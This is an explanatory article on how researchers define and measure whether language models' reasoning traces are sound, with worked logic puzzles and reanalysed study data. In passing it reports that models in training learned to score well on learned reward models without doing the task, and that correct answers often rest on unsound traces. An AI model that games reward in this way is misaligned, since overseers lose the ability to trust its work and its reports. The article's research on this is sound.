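# Sound and unsound reasoning traces in language models: definition, measurement and what they show about competence

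## What is a reasoning trace, and what does it mean to call one sound?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text of intermediate steps that a language model writes before or alongside its answer. For example, a chatbot asked whether one statement follows from three others will usually write anything from a few lines to several pages of working before it gives a verdict. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers use these traces to find bugs, audit software agents and support claims about how well models reason. Those uses are safest when the steps follow logically, which a correct answer does not guarantee. The terms for describing whether steps follow logically come from the field of logic.

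### Valid arguments and sound arguments

An argument has premises, which are the statements it starts from, and a conclusion. When the conclusion follows from the premises, logicians say that the premises entail it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* describes one standard way to make "follows" precise: an argument is valid if it has no counterexample, meaning no circumstance in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. A deductive inference has to meet this standard, while the premises of an inductive inference only make its conclusion likely. For example, if every swan observed so far has been white and Smoothy is a swan, it is reasonable to expect Smoothy to be white, but Smoothy may still be black.

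An argument is valid if true premises would guarantee a true conclusion, so a valid argument can have false premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. Textbooks call an argument sound only if it is valid and its premises are true. A sound argument always has a true conclusion, but a bad argument can have one too. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, popes live in the Vatican and John Paul II lives in the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. The encyclopedia treats all three statements as true, but the argument is invalid. The same form of argument would prove that the Earth is a basketball, because basketballs are round and so is the Earth.

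Research on language models mostly uses "sound" in a narrower way. Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning*, call a model's reasoning sound when it "logically follows from the statements at hand", whether or not those statements are true. Their puzzles concern marbles in a hypothetical box, and the premises are true by stipulation, so the textbook difference between valid and sound disappears. From here on, a sound trace is one in which every step follows from the premises given and the earlier steps. A trace that misquotes a premise and then reasons correctly from the misquotation is unsound, because its steps must follow from the premises as the problem states them. Several groups, including Puduppully and colleagues, use "valid trace" for much the same property.

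### One marble problem, worked twice

Mondorf and Plank took their twelve puzzles from a psychology experiment that Van der Henst and colleagues published in 2002. The first has three premises:

1. There is a white marble or a black marble in the box, but not both.
2. There is a black marble or a pink marble, but not both.
3. There is a pink marble if and only if there is a gray marble.

The task is to decide whether the premises imply the statement "if there is a white marble, then there is a gray marble". Suppose there is a white marble. Then there is no black marble (premise 1), so there is a pink one (premise 2), and therefore a gray one (premise 3). The statement follows, so the right answer is "True". Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-70B wrote this same chain of reasoning when Mondorf and Plank gave it the puzzle.

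The problem is small enough that we can confirm the answer by listing cases. Only two boxes satisfy all three premises, one holding white, pink and gray marbles and the other holding only black ones. Neither is a counterexample. The first has a gray marble to go with its white one, and the second has no white marble, so it cannot break a rule about what must accompany one.

A second chain, constructed for illustration, drops both negations. There is a white marble, so there is a black one; there is a black one, so there is a pink one; there is a pink one, so there is a gray one. The answer is again "True", but only the third step is valid. The first step contradicts premise 1, and a box with white, pink and gray marbles is a counterexample. The second contradicts premise 2, and a box with only black marbles is a counterexample. The answer is still correct because the two dropped negations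 cancel out.

If the problem had contained only one "but not both", the same slip would have given the wrong answer. LLaMA-2-13B, a smaller model of the same family, made a similar slip on a puzzle in which brown goes with yellow, yellow excludes green, green goes with purple and purple goes with olive. It correctly wrote that a brown marble means no green one, but then continued to purple and olive as if there were a green marble, and answered "True" instead of "False". Mondorf and Plank found overlooked negations of this kind in all five models they tested.

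### Reasoning models and outcome reward

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and each new token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that written steps help because a transformer, the standard architecture, can do only a fixed number of sequential operations to produce each token. A problem that needs more has to be spread over many tokens, with partial results written down in between. They cite a theoretical analysis by Merrill and Sabharwal in which an idealized transformer, given enough written steps, can simulate any step-by-step computation of matching length.

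At first researchers obtained traces with prompts such as "Let's think step by step". A reasoning model is a language model with further training that makes it write a long trace without being asked. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the training loop. The model receives a question and writes its intermediate tokens, then a clearly marked answer. A program checks the answer, and training adjusts the model so that sequences ending in correct answers become more likely. They also warn that users do not always see the trace. R1 shows all of it, often pages for a simple question. o1 hides its trace and sometimes offers a tidied summary, and a judgment about that summary may not hold for the trace.

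The training signal in this loop is an outcome reward, which depends on the final answer and not on the steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as R(x, y) = 1 if a checker accepts the answer y to the problem x, and 0 otherwise. A process reward is a sum r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, in which each term scores one step given the problem and the previous steps. Process rewards give denser feedback, but they are harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier to exploit.

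DeepSeek chose the first kind. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward for the early version, R1-Zero, was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward for the correct answer and a format reward for placing the reasoning between designated tags. The developers left out learned reward models, including any that would score steps, because they had seen models in large-scale training learn to score well on them without doing the task. On the marble problem, this type of reward would be the same for the sound chain and the chain with two dropped negations.

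Training on outcomes may still improve the steps as a side effect, but the evidence is mixed. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to solve mazes by writing out the operations of a search algorithm, which a program can check one by one. They then applied the reinforcement-learning method that DeepSeek had used. On the type of maze it had trained on, one model's rate of correct plans rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of those correct plans with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. A second model, trained on another type of maze, also solved more mazes of that type, and its share of valid traces stayed at 97 to 98%. Outcome reward does not check the steps, and evidently it can make traces less sound but does not always do so.

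Final-answer accuracy, the share of problems on which a model's last answer is correct, also ignores the reasoning. It is easy to compute, and most benchmarks report it. In a true-or-false task, however, a model can score points without reasoning. Six of the twelve marble conclusions follow from their premises, so a model that answered "True" every time would score 50%.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

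Soundness concerns the relation between a trace and a problem, so anyone who has both can, in principle, check it. Faithfulness concerns whether the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing this by changing a step that ought to affect the solution and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. If the answer stays the same through many such changes, the trace is weak evidence about the model's computation.

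A trace can have either property without the other. If a model actually depends on the false step from white to black, its trace is faithful but unsound. If an irrelevant cue in the prompt determines the answer and the model then writes out a flawless proof, the trace is sound but unfaithful. For this reason, Puduppully and colleagues, who check traces for validity, draw no conclusions about faithfulness. They point out that an invalid trace does not rule out useful internal computation.

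Researchers disagree about how worrying this is. Kambhampati and colleagues object to the phrase "reasoning trace" because it suggests a window onto thinking. By their account, the "aha" in R1's output, which many readers took for a moment of insight, affects the model's next pass only by adding one more token to the context. They prefer the neutral term "derivational trace". "Reasoning trace" remains the common name, but people can use it to mean only a stretch of text. Nwadike and colleagues treat faithfulness as something to measure and improve, and they hold that validity bears more directly on claims about reasoning ability. We can judge whether a trace is sound without settling this dispute, just as we can check a proof without knowing how its author came up with it. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves ask whether the prompt and the intermediate tokens lead logically to the solution.

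Plausibility is weaker than either property. A plausible trace only reads like good reasoning, and the difference can be hard to spot. Puduppully and colleagues use computer-generated school maths problems, for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step should use. In one problem, each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (an ileum is a section of gut), and each salt marsh has 21 manatees. A trace that finds a manatee's total organs by adding 18 to the number of manatees, instead of the number of glands, gets the correct total because both numbers are 21, even though the sum makes no sense.

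Some errors in a reasoning trace can be found only by comparing the trace with the problem's premises. Such errors were common in one study, which trained a small model only on correct, minimal solutions and then tested it on problems longer than any in its training. On the longest problems, 750 correct answers came with an invalid trace, and 384 of those traces showed no fault of form or arithmetic when read on their own.

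### Right and wrong answers, sound and unsound traces

A trace can be sound or unsound whether its answer is right or wrong. All four combinations occur in the responses Mondorf and Plank collected from 2023 models.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound trace** | LLaMA-2-70B: white, so no black, so pink, so gray. Answer: "True". | Mistral-7B-Instruct: no olive, so brown, so gray, so no maroon. Answer to "if no olive, then maroon": "True". |
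| **Unsound trace** | LLaMA-2-70B: no blue, so no red, so no white, so pink. Answer to "if no blue, then pink": "True". | LLaMA-2-13B: brown, so yellow, so no green, yet purple, so olive. Answer to "if brown, then olive": "True". |

The lower left cell contains the cases that final-answer accuracy misses. In that puzzle, blue and red go together, the box holds either red or white but not both, and white and pink go together. The model validly inferred from no blue that there was no red. It should then have concluded that there was a white marble, but it wrote that there was none. From the absence of white it inferred pink, which contradicts the third premise. The two errors cancelled and the answer was correct, much as in the constructed chain.

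The upper right cell, sound reasoning with a wrong answer, is possible because the submitted answer can differ from what the steps established. Valid steps from the given premises cannot reach a conclusion those premises exclude, but a model can still submit one. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model, correctly derived that a box without an olive marble has no maroon one, then answered that the opposite statement followed. The two annotators marked the reasoning as sound and the answer as wrong.

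A trace can also land in this cell because the checking program misses an error. The program that Puduppully and colleagues use verifies which quantities a step combines but not the operation, so a trace that multiplies where it should add can pass and end in a wrong number. Valmeekam and colleagues' maze checker, by contrast, counts a mismatch between the trace and the submitted plan as an error in the trace. By that rule, the Mistral response would move down a row and count as unsound.

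## How is soundness defined for a single step and for a whole trace?

Whether Mistral's response to the olive-marble puzzle counts as sound depends on how soundness is defined. A definition must specify what a step may rely on and how judgments of single steps combine into a judgment of the whole trace. Several groups have written definitions precise enough to compare.

### Steps as moves in a formal proof

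Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, made soundness checkable by a program. Their dataset, PrOntoQA, contains true-or-false questions about categories. One problem states, among other things, that Fae is a cat, that cats are carnivores and that no carnivore is herbivorous. The model has to decide whether "Fae is not herbivorous" is true or false. A program writes these sentences from logical formulas with a very simple grammar, so a second program can translate the model's sentences back into formulas. It then tests whether each formula is provable from the problem's statements and whatever the trace has already proved.

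The reference proofs, which Saparov and He call gold proofs, repeatedly apply a form of modus ponens that infers g(a) from ∀x (f(x) → g(x)) and f(a). For example, if every cat is a carnivore and Fae is a cat, then Fae is a carnivore. A step is strictly valid if this rule is enough to prove it, and broadly valid if the proof needs a stronger system of logic. "Cats are mammals" follows from "cats are carnivores" and "carnivores are mammals", but the step is only broadly valid because the rule cannot prove a conclusion about a whole category. Any other step is invalid.

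Saparov and He also ask whether a step is atomic, meaning that exactly one application of a rule proves it. A trace that goes straight from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" has skipped "Fae is a carnivore", so the step is valid but not atomic. Their remaining property is utility. A step is misleading if its premises belong to the gold proof but its conclusion does not. For example, concluding "Fae is a mammal" may be valid but not help show that Fae is not herbivorous. The label applies only to the step that leaves the gold proof. If the trace continues to "Fae is a vertebrate", that step does not count as misleading, because one of its premises already lies outside the gold proof.

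Saparov and He count a whole proof as correct if some path of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the conclusion. Under strict proof accuracy, every step on the path must be strictly valid, atomic and not misleading. "Skip" proof accuracy also accepts steps that skip an intermediate conclusion, broad proof accuracy also accepts broadly valid steps, and the most permissive version accepts both kinds. A correct proof can therefore contain invalid steps, as long as they are off the path.

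They recommend the permissive version because it agreed best with final-answer accuracy in 48 experiments with OpenAI models from 2022 and earlier, while strict proof accuracy agreed poorly. This is a weak reason if the aim is to find out whether right answers rest on right reasoning, because a measure chosen for tracking the answers cannot serve as an independent check on them. A better reason is that people also skip steps when they explain their reasoning, and a skipped step is not a mistake.

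A practical drawback of utility is that it requires a gold proof for every problem. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with relevance in its evaluation framework, FineLogic. A step is relevant if a later step uses its conclusion. Relevance is easier to establish, but it is a different property. For example, if a trace goes from "Fae is a mammal" to "Fae is a vertebrate" and stops there, "Fae is a mammal" is misleading by Saparov and He's test but relevant by FineLogic's.

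FineLogic also scores whole solutions. Let vₜ be 1 if step t is valid and 0 if it is not. A trace of T steps then scores

v₁ × v₂ × … × v_T

and the "all valid" score is the share of traces for which this product is 1. Zhou and colleagues compute "all relevant" and "all atomic" scores in the same way. There is no longer any path to look for, and one invalid aside brings the product to 0.

### Claims that follow from earlier claims

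PrOntoQA's method works only where a program can turn every sentence into a formula. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, give a definition for ordinary language. They write a problem and its trace as one list of claims,

(C₁, …, Cₙ, Cₙ₊₁, …, Cₙ₊ₘ).

The first n claims are base claims, which come from the problem and which the definition takes as given. The other m are derived claims, which the model wrote. A claim can range from a single statement to a whole proof, so the definition does not fix how long a step is.

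An entailment model, written E, takes a list of claims and a hypothesis and returns a number from 0 to 1, the probability that the list entails the hypothesis. Suppose Sarah has put on her running shoes and stretched by the sidewalk, and the sun is setting. An entailment model might return 0.85 for the hypothesis that she is going for an evening run. A trace is hard-sound if, for every k from 1 to m,

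E((C₁, …, Cₙ₊ₖ₋₁), Cₙ₊ₖ) = 1.

Everything before a derived claim must entail it with certainty. The evening run, at 0.85, doesn't meet this requirement. Neither does "Sarah lives in Philadelphia", although nothing in the story contradicts it. You et al. point out that a claim that isn't entailed is not necessarily false.

They distinguish several ways for a step to be unsound, with an algebra example adapted from a survey. The problem gives the equation x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, and the trace copies it with 3/5 on the right. That step is ungrounded, because it misreports the problem. The trace then cross-multiplies to get 5x = 9x − 20. This step is invalid, since even the miscopied equation gives 9x − 21. Finally the trace solves its own equation and gets x = 5. The algebra in that last line is correct, but the line is still unsound because it inherits the earlier mistakes. (The right solution is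 x = 14.)

The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) shows that the same false sentence can be ungrounded in one problem and invalid in another. For example, the claim that Einstein died in 1965 is ungrounded if the problem gives 1955 as the year of his death, but it is an invalid inference if the problem gives only his birth year, 1879, and his age at death, 76.

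In the formula for hard soundness, each condition includes all the earlier claims as premises, even bad ones. The line x = 5 therefore meets its own condition, and the trace fails only because of the two lines before it. Contradictions make this worse because, in classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement. Once a trace has contradicted the problem, any later step would pass. ARES, You and colleagues' own error-detection method, avoids this by letting a step rely only on claims that have themselves passed.

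Suppositions also cause a problem for hard soundness. The sound chain for the first marble problem begins "Suppose there is a white marble", but the premises do not entail that there is one. Under a literal reading of hard soundness, that line fails, and so does the whole proof, even though the proof is correct. We can fix this by adding the supposition to the base claims for as long as it is in force, or by rewriting each line as a conditional, such as "if there is a white marble, there is no black one". Proofs by contradiction and by cases need the same treatment.

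### From the trace to the submitted answer

A definition that covers only the steps leaves out whether the answer follows from the trace. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) studied questions that a model can answer only by combining facts from several passages. One question asks whether *Please Give* or *Moonstruck* has the director who was born first. The model Qwen3-8B correctly reported from the passages that Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck* and was born in 1926, and that Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give* and was born in 1960. It concluded that Jewison was born first, but gave *Please Give* as its answer.

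Chu and colleagues separate what went right here from what went wrong. Let q be the question, D the evidence supplied with it, and y a response made up of a trace of steps s₁, …, s_T and an answer a. For each step, ℓ(sₜ | D, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) is 1 if the evidence and the preceding steps support it, and 0 if they do not. Local soundness is the product

L(y) = ∏ ℓ(sₜ | D, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁),

taken over the substantive steps only. A step is substantive if deleting it would remove a factual claim, an inference, a computation, a judgment about what the evidence covers, or the identification of a person or thing. Headings, plans and restatements of the question drop out of the product. If one step makes several claims and one of them lacks support, the whole step scores 0.

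The link to the answer has two parts. A response is aligned, A(y) = 1, if the trace pursues what the question asked for. It has closure, C(y) = 1, if the trace's own claims, taken as premises, establish the submitted answer. Global sufficiency requires both:

G(y) = A(y) × C(y).

The film response has L = 1, A = 1 and C = 0. Chu and colleagues call this failure answer decoupling: the model submits a different answer from the correct one its trace establishes. If the trace had stopped after Jewison's date of birth, the failure would have been incomplete reasoning, because the trace's claims would not have been enough to determine the answer. If the trace had compared the films' release dates, it would have failed on alignment, a failure they call path deviation. Mistral's marble response is another case of answer decoupling.

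A trace can have closure even if its claims are false. Suppose Qwen had given Jewison's year of birth as 1970 and answered *Please Give*. That trace would be locally unsound but would still have closure, since a director born in 1970 is younger than one born in 1960. When judging closure, a reader may draw an inference that the trace's claims directly imply, but may not use the evidence to supply a fact that the trace never mentions.

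Together, the three conditions guarantee a correct answer if the evidence supports exactly one. Sound steps give true claims, closure links them to the submitted answer, and alignment ensures that it answers the right question. Chu and colleagues therefore checked their annotators' work by reviewing again any response labeled locally sound, aligned and closed that had a wrong answer.

### The first false step

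Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, needed a definition for harder material, the numbered solutions that three frontier models wrote to physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. They label each trace twice, independently. One label records whether the final answer is correct. The other, which concerns the reasoning, is the number of the first step that states a falsehood. The falsehood may misdescribe the problem, get the physics or mathematics wrong, or misreport what the trace said before. A trace with no such step gets no number. In symbols,

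first false step = min { t : step t asserts something false }.

This rule counts a claim as an error only if it is false, whereas You and colleagues require entailment. A plausible claim with no argument behind it is therefore not an error, and neither is an omitted proof. If a trace omits a derivation and then states a wrong result, the error is the wrong result.

The rule is otherwise strict. A false statement counts as an error even if the trace later corrects it or it has no bearing on the answer. A model may try a method and drop it without penalty, but any step that makes a false claim during the attempt is an error. For instance, a model that applies conservation of energy incorrectly has made an error even if it then abandons the approach and never uses the result.

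Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators a boundary case. In the problem, a body falls from height R, but step 2 of the trace has 2R, and the later steps use 2R consistently. An unrelated mistake in step 7 determines the wrong numerical answer. The label is still step 2, because the researchers chose to mark the earliest error rather than the most damaging one. Working out which step caused the wrong answer takes a second and less reliable judgment.

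This means the step label doesn't show how much an error matters, so Yeadon and colleagues later sorted the errors in traces with correct answers by role. An error may belong to an exploratory branch or be repaired before the conclusion, concern a supplementary claim, or be a slip in numbers or algebra that leaves the requested result unchanged. Any other error is substantive, meaning a failure in the part of the argument that supports the answer. Chu and colleagues use "substantive" differently, for any step that asserts or infers something, even a pointless one.

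### Where the definitions disagree

The definitions differ most clearly on skipped steps. Strict proof accuracy and FineLogic's atomicity score penalize them. Hard soundness, local soundness and the first-false-step rule do not, provided that the conclusion does follow or is at least not false. Lee and Hockenmaier treat a skipped step as a problem of coherence rather than validity. If a step is deleted from a correct trace, the next one is still valid but becomes incoherent, because the reader can no longer see where it came from. In a deductive problem, the right answer follows from the premises, so a trace that contains only that answer is hard-sound, even if the answer was a lucky guess. Definitions that allow gaps can be used to find errors in the reasoning that a model wrote down, but judging whether it wrote down enough to count as reasoning takes some requirement on the size of steps.

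The definitions treat background knowledge differently, depending on the task. Saparov and He try to prevent it from helping. Many of their problems concern invented categories such as the "wumpus", and others use real words with rules that are false of the real world, such as "all mammals are cats". Chu and colleagues let annotators use general knowledge to understand a sentence but not to supply a missing fact. Yeadon and colleagues' annotators have to accept true physics from outside the problem and reject false physics, because a physics question does not list the laws needed to answer it. Under You and colleagues' definition, the role of background knowledge depends on the entailment model. In their experiments this is usually a prompted language model, whose judgments draw on its own background knowledge.

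Definitions of soundness for a single step differ in how they treat errors inherited from earlier steps. Saparov and He's program lets later steps use a conclusion only once it has been proved, so a step that depends on an invalid one is invalid too. FineLogic checks whether a step follows from the premises it uses, so a correct inference from a false intermediate result can pass. Chu and colleagues' materials support both treatments, since their formula refers to preceding steps but their guideline for marking an inference as invalid refers to preceding *sound* steps. Yeadon and colleagues record only the first error, so they don't have to decide how to treat later steps that inherit it. The choice affects any count of sound steps, but not a verdict that requires every step to be sound, because the original error is enough to fail the trace. The three lines of algebra above contain either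 two or three unsound steps, depending on the definition.

Abandoned branches matter more as traces get longer, since reasoning models often try an approach and give it up. A valid detour does not count against a trace under hard soundness, local soundness or the first-false-step rule. Saparov and He would mark the step where it leaves the gold proof as misleading, though the proof can still be correct. FineLogic's "all relevant" score is the strictest, because an abandoned branch ends in a conclusion that no later step uses. If the branch contains a false claim, the trace passes only under the path-based measures. The formula for hard soundness keeps every claim as a premise, even if the next line retracts it.

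The largest disagreement is over whether one bad step makes the whole trace unsound. It does under FineLogic's "all valid" score, hard soundness and local soundness. Yeadon and colleagues also give a trace an error label if it contains a single false claim. Nwadike and colleagues justify this strictness by arguing that people use traces for teaching, debugging and running agents that call software tools, where one wrong intermediate step can do damage even if the final answer is right. For example, an agent might delete the wrong file partway through a task and still finish with a correct answer. The path-based approach fits better if the question is only whether a good argument supports the answer.

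Because a trace is sound only if every step is sound, the verdict also depends on length. Suppose, for illustration, that each step is sound with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that a trace of T steps is sound is then 0.95ᵀ, or about 74% for 6 steps, 36% for 20 and 8% for 50. A model that writes long traces can thus have a much lower soundness rate than a terse one, even if their individual steps are equally likely to be sound. Splitting the same text into finer steps need not change the verdict, but each additional claim is another chance for error. Soundness rates for models with very different styles are therefore hard to compare unless the comparison also reports trace length or the share of sound steps.

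### One trace under every definition

A small constructed example makes the differences concrete. The problem has five premises:

1. Pip is a wren.
2. Every wren is a songbird.
3. Every songbird is a bird.
4. Every bird has feathers.
5. No wren is large.

The task is to decide whether it is true that Pip has feathers. A model writes this trace and answers "True":

1. Pip is a wren and every wren is a songbird, so Pip is a songbird.
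2. Every songbird is a mammal, so Pip is a mammal.
3. Correction: the problem says that every songbird is a bird, so step 2 is withdrawn.
4. Pip therefore has feathers.
5. Pip is also large.
6. Since Pip has feathers, the statement is true.

The answer is correct. Step 2 misquotes premise 3, and step 3 corrects the mistake. Step 4 skips the intermediate conclusion that Pip is a bird. Step 5 contradicts premise 5, but nothing depends on that step.

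Saparov and He's parser could not read the withdrawal in step 3, so a person has to apply their definitions. A path runs from the premises through steps 1, 4 and 6 to the answer. Step 4 is strictly valid but not atomic, so the proof is correct under "skip" proof accuracy but incorrect under strict proof accuracy. The errors in steps 2 and 5 don't affect either result because those steps are not on the path.

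FineLogic gives the trace 0 for "all valid" because steps 2 and 5 are invalid, 0 for "all atomic" because step 4 is not atomic, and 0 for "all relevant" because no later step uses Pip's size. Hard soundness also fails at steps 2 and 5. Step 5 also causes the problem with contradictions described above, because the claims now state that Pip is large and imply that Pip is not. In classical logic, any claim at step 6 would then follow.

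By Chu and colleagues' criteria, steps 2 and 5 are substantive and unsupported, so L = 0. The trace addresses the right question and its claims establish the submitted answer, so A = 1, C = 1 and G = 1. Closure depends on step 4, which states that birds have feathers. If the trace had gone straight from step 3 to the answer, closure would have failed, because a reader may not take premise 4 from the problem. Under Yeadon and colleagues' rule, the first false step is step 2. Their later sorting would class the error as repaired, and step 5 would get no label because they label only the first false step.

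The table gives these verdicts and then the verdicts on three edited traces, each of which keeps one defect and corrects the others.

| Criterion | Full trace | Only the skipped inference | Only the repaired mistake | Only the side error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict proof accuracy | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct | Correct |
| "Skip" proof accuracy | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| All steps valid | No | Yes | No | No |
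| Hard soundness | No | Yes | No | No |
| Local soundness (L) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Global sufficiency (G) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First false step | Step 2 | None | Step 2 | The claim that Pip is large |

Strict proof accuracy and hard soundness disagree on all three edited traces. Strict proof accuracy restricts the size of steps on the path to the answer, while hard soundness requires everything in the trace to be true. Low scores on the two measures would therefore support different criticisms of a model.

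Adding the remark "Wrens build nests" to a flawless version of the trace shows how checking for entailment differs from checking for falsity. The remark is true of real wrens, but nothing in the problem supports it, so the trace fails on "all steps valid", hard soundness and local soundness. It has no error under Yeadon and colleagues' rule, because no step is false.

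## In logic puzzles, do models that answer correctly also reason soundly?

In the study that tested this most directly, models that answered correctly mostly did not reason soundly. Mondorf and Plank had two annotators judge both the answer and the reasoning in 300 responses to the marble puzzles. Their published totals imply that about 62% of the right answers came with unsound reasoning, although nearly every sound trace ended in a right answer. The models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones.

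The five models were three sizes of LLaMA-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-7B-Instruct, and Zephyr-7B-β, a relative of Mistral with further training on AI feedback. Each model attempted all twelve puzzles five times with different random seeds, for 60 responses per model. The prompt asked the model to think aloud and finish with "True" or "False". Mondorf and Plank included no worked examples, because an example might have steered the model toward one way of reasoning. Two trained students independently labeled each response's strategy, soundness and answer, and they agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa 0.98).

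### How people and models work through the puzzles

The puzzles come from research on human reasoning. In *Strategies in sentential reasoning*, Van der Henst and colleagues identified five strategies that people develop for such problems. Yang, van der Henst and Johnson-Laird had described what appears to be the same marble experiment in *Strategies and Tactics in Sentential Reasoning* (2000). Eight Princeton undergraduates with no training in logic solved twelve puzzles with pencil and paper while a camera recorded what they said and drew.

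In one puzzle, a box holds a blue marble if and only if it holds a white one, either a white or a red marble but not both, and a red marble if and only if it holds a pink one. It does not follow that if the box holds a blue marble, it also holds a pink one. The table shows how each strategy applies to this puzzle and how often people and models used each one, as a share of all the strategies they used.

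| Strategy | Working | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental diagram | Draw every possible box: blue and white, or red and pink. | 34% | 0% |
| Supposition following | Suppose blue. Then white, so no red, so no pink. | 21% | 36–55% |
| Chain construction | If blue then white; if white then no red; if no red then no pink. | 25% | 11–47% |
| Compound | Merge two premises into "if blue then no red", then merge that with the third. | 19% | 3–38% |
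| Concatenation | Join the premises into one long statement and read the conclusion off it. | 0% | 1–9% |
| Symbolic | Translate into logical symbols or build a truth table. | Not seen | 0–17% |

Mondorf and Plank suspect that people drew diagrams because they had paper. The models' most common strategies differed by family. Zephyr mostly followed suppositions, for example, while the two larger LLaMA-2 models used chains slightly more than any other strategy. No strategy was reliable for every model. LLaMA-2-70B was good at following suppositions but poor at symbolic work, whereas Mistral often went wrong with suppositions and did better with chains, compound inferences and symbols.

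All eight students got every puzzle right. The experimenters wanted puzzles that required thought but caused few errors, and the premises in this experiment allowed only two possible boxes. In a later experiment, errors rose from 8% to 20% as the number of possibilities increased from one to three. Even on the easy puzzles, Yang and colleagues note, the students "were not always right for the right reasons". A correct answer therefore doesn't guarantee sound reasoning in people or models, though there is no soundness rate for the students to compare with the models'.

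### Where the reasoning went wrong

One common error was to prove only half of an exclusive "or". Proving "purple or orange, but not both" by chains takes one chain to show that purple excludes orange and another to show that without purple there must be orange. Yang and colleagues found that people usually build just one. LLaMA-2-70B did the same on a puzzle in which the box holds all or none of purple, yellow and blue, and holds blue or orange but not both. It showed that purple excludes orange, then answered "True". The answer was right because the missing half also holds. The annotators marked the chain as sound but the conclusion drawn from it as invalid, so whether this trace counts as sound depends on whether the last inference is assessed too.

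The same shortcut fails on a similar puzzle. The box contains a pink marble if and only if it contains an olive one, an olive marble requires a brown one, and the box holds a brown or a black marble but not both. In two separate responses, LLaMA-2-70B argued that pink excludes black and answered "True" to the proposed conclusion, "pink or black, but not both". The conclusion does not follow, because a box with only a brown marble satisfies all three premises and contains neither pink nor black.

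Models also denied the antecedent, which means inferring "if not A, then not B" from "if A, then B". In puzzle 12, blue and brown go together, white goes with green and green with purple, and the box holds brown or white but not both. LLaMA-2-70B correctly inferred that blue excludes white, then cited "if white, then green" to conclude that blue also excludes green. The annotators called this a fallacy, and that conditional alone doesn't support the conclusion. But the puzzle states that white and green go together in both directions, so the premises do entail it. The step is therefore acceptable if the premises only have to entail each claim, but not if the reason given must also support it. The next inference fails under both definitions, because the model used "if green, then purple" to conclude that blue brings purple, although it had just ruled out green.

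That last slip is the dropped negation described earlier. Other responses stopped reasoning too soon. On the puzzle about blue, red, white and pink marbles, Mistral treated "if and only if" as meaning that two marbles exclude each other. It considered three cases without working them through, wrote that it could not definitively confirm the conclusion, and answered "False", although the conclusion does follow.

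### Accuracy and soundness for each model

The table converts Mondorf and Plank's percentages into counts out of 60. The last column is the number of right answers minus the number of sound traces. At least that many right answers must have had unsound reasoning, even if every sound trace ended in a right answer.

| Model | Right answers | Sound traces | Right but unsound, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
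| LLaMA-2-70B | 34 (56.7%) | 19 (31.7%) | 15 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 33 (55.0%) | 15 (25.0%) | 18 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 28 (46.7%) | 0 (0%) | 28 |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 27 (45.0%) | 15 (25.0%) | 12 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 24 (40.0%) | 9 (15.0%) | 15 |
| All five | 146 (48.7%) | 58 (19.3%) | 88 |

Every model's accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. LLaMA-2-7B produced no sound traces, yet it gave more correct answers than the 13B model, which produced nine. Within the LLaMA-2 family, soundness rose steadily with model size, but accuracy did not. Small differences in accuracy mean little here, since Zephyr's score had a standard deviation of 15.5 points across the five seeds.

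### What the correlation of 0.45 implies

Mondorf and Plank report a correlation of 0.45 between right answers and sound reasoning across the 300 responses. They call it moderate and conclude that accuracy is not a reliable sign of reasoning ability. Because both labels are yes-or-no, the correlation and the total for each label are enough to calculate how many responses were both right and sound.

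Call that number b. With 146 right and 154 wrong answers, and 58 sound and 242 unsound traces, the correlation is

r = (300b − 146 × 58) / √(146 × 154 × 58 × 242) ≈ (300b − 8,468) / 17,765.

The value of r rounds to 0.44 if b is 54, 0.45 if b is 55, and 0.47 if b is 56. Only 55 fits, and subtraction gives the other cells.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound trace** | 55 | 3 | 58 |
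| **Unsound trace** | 91 | 151 | 242 |
| **Total** | 146 | 154 | 300 |

Of the 146 right answers, 91 (62%) had unsound reasoning, but 55 of the 58 sound traces (95%) ended in a right answer. A correlation between correctness and soundness cannot show this difference because it treats the two labels symmetrically.

The correlation could not have been much higher. Even if all 58 sound traces had ended in right answers, r would have been only about 0.50, because a value near 1 requires the numbers of sound traces and right answers to be nearly equal. Calling 0.45 "moderate" therefore understates how well soundness predicted a right answer. Mondorf and Plank's conclusion about accuracy still stands and hardly depends on the correlation, because with 146 right answers and only 58 sound traces, at least 88 of the right answers (60%) must have come from unsound traces.

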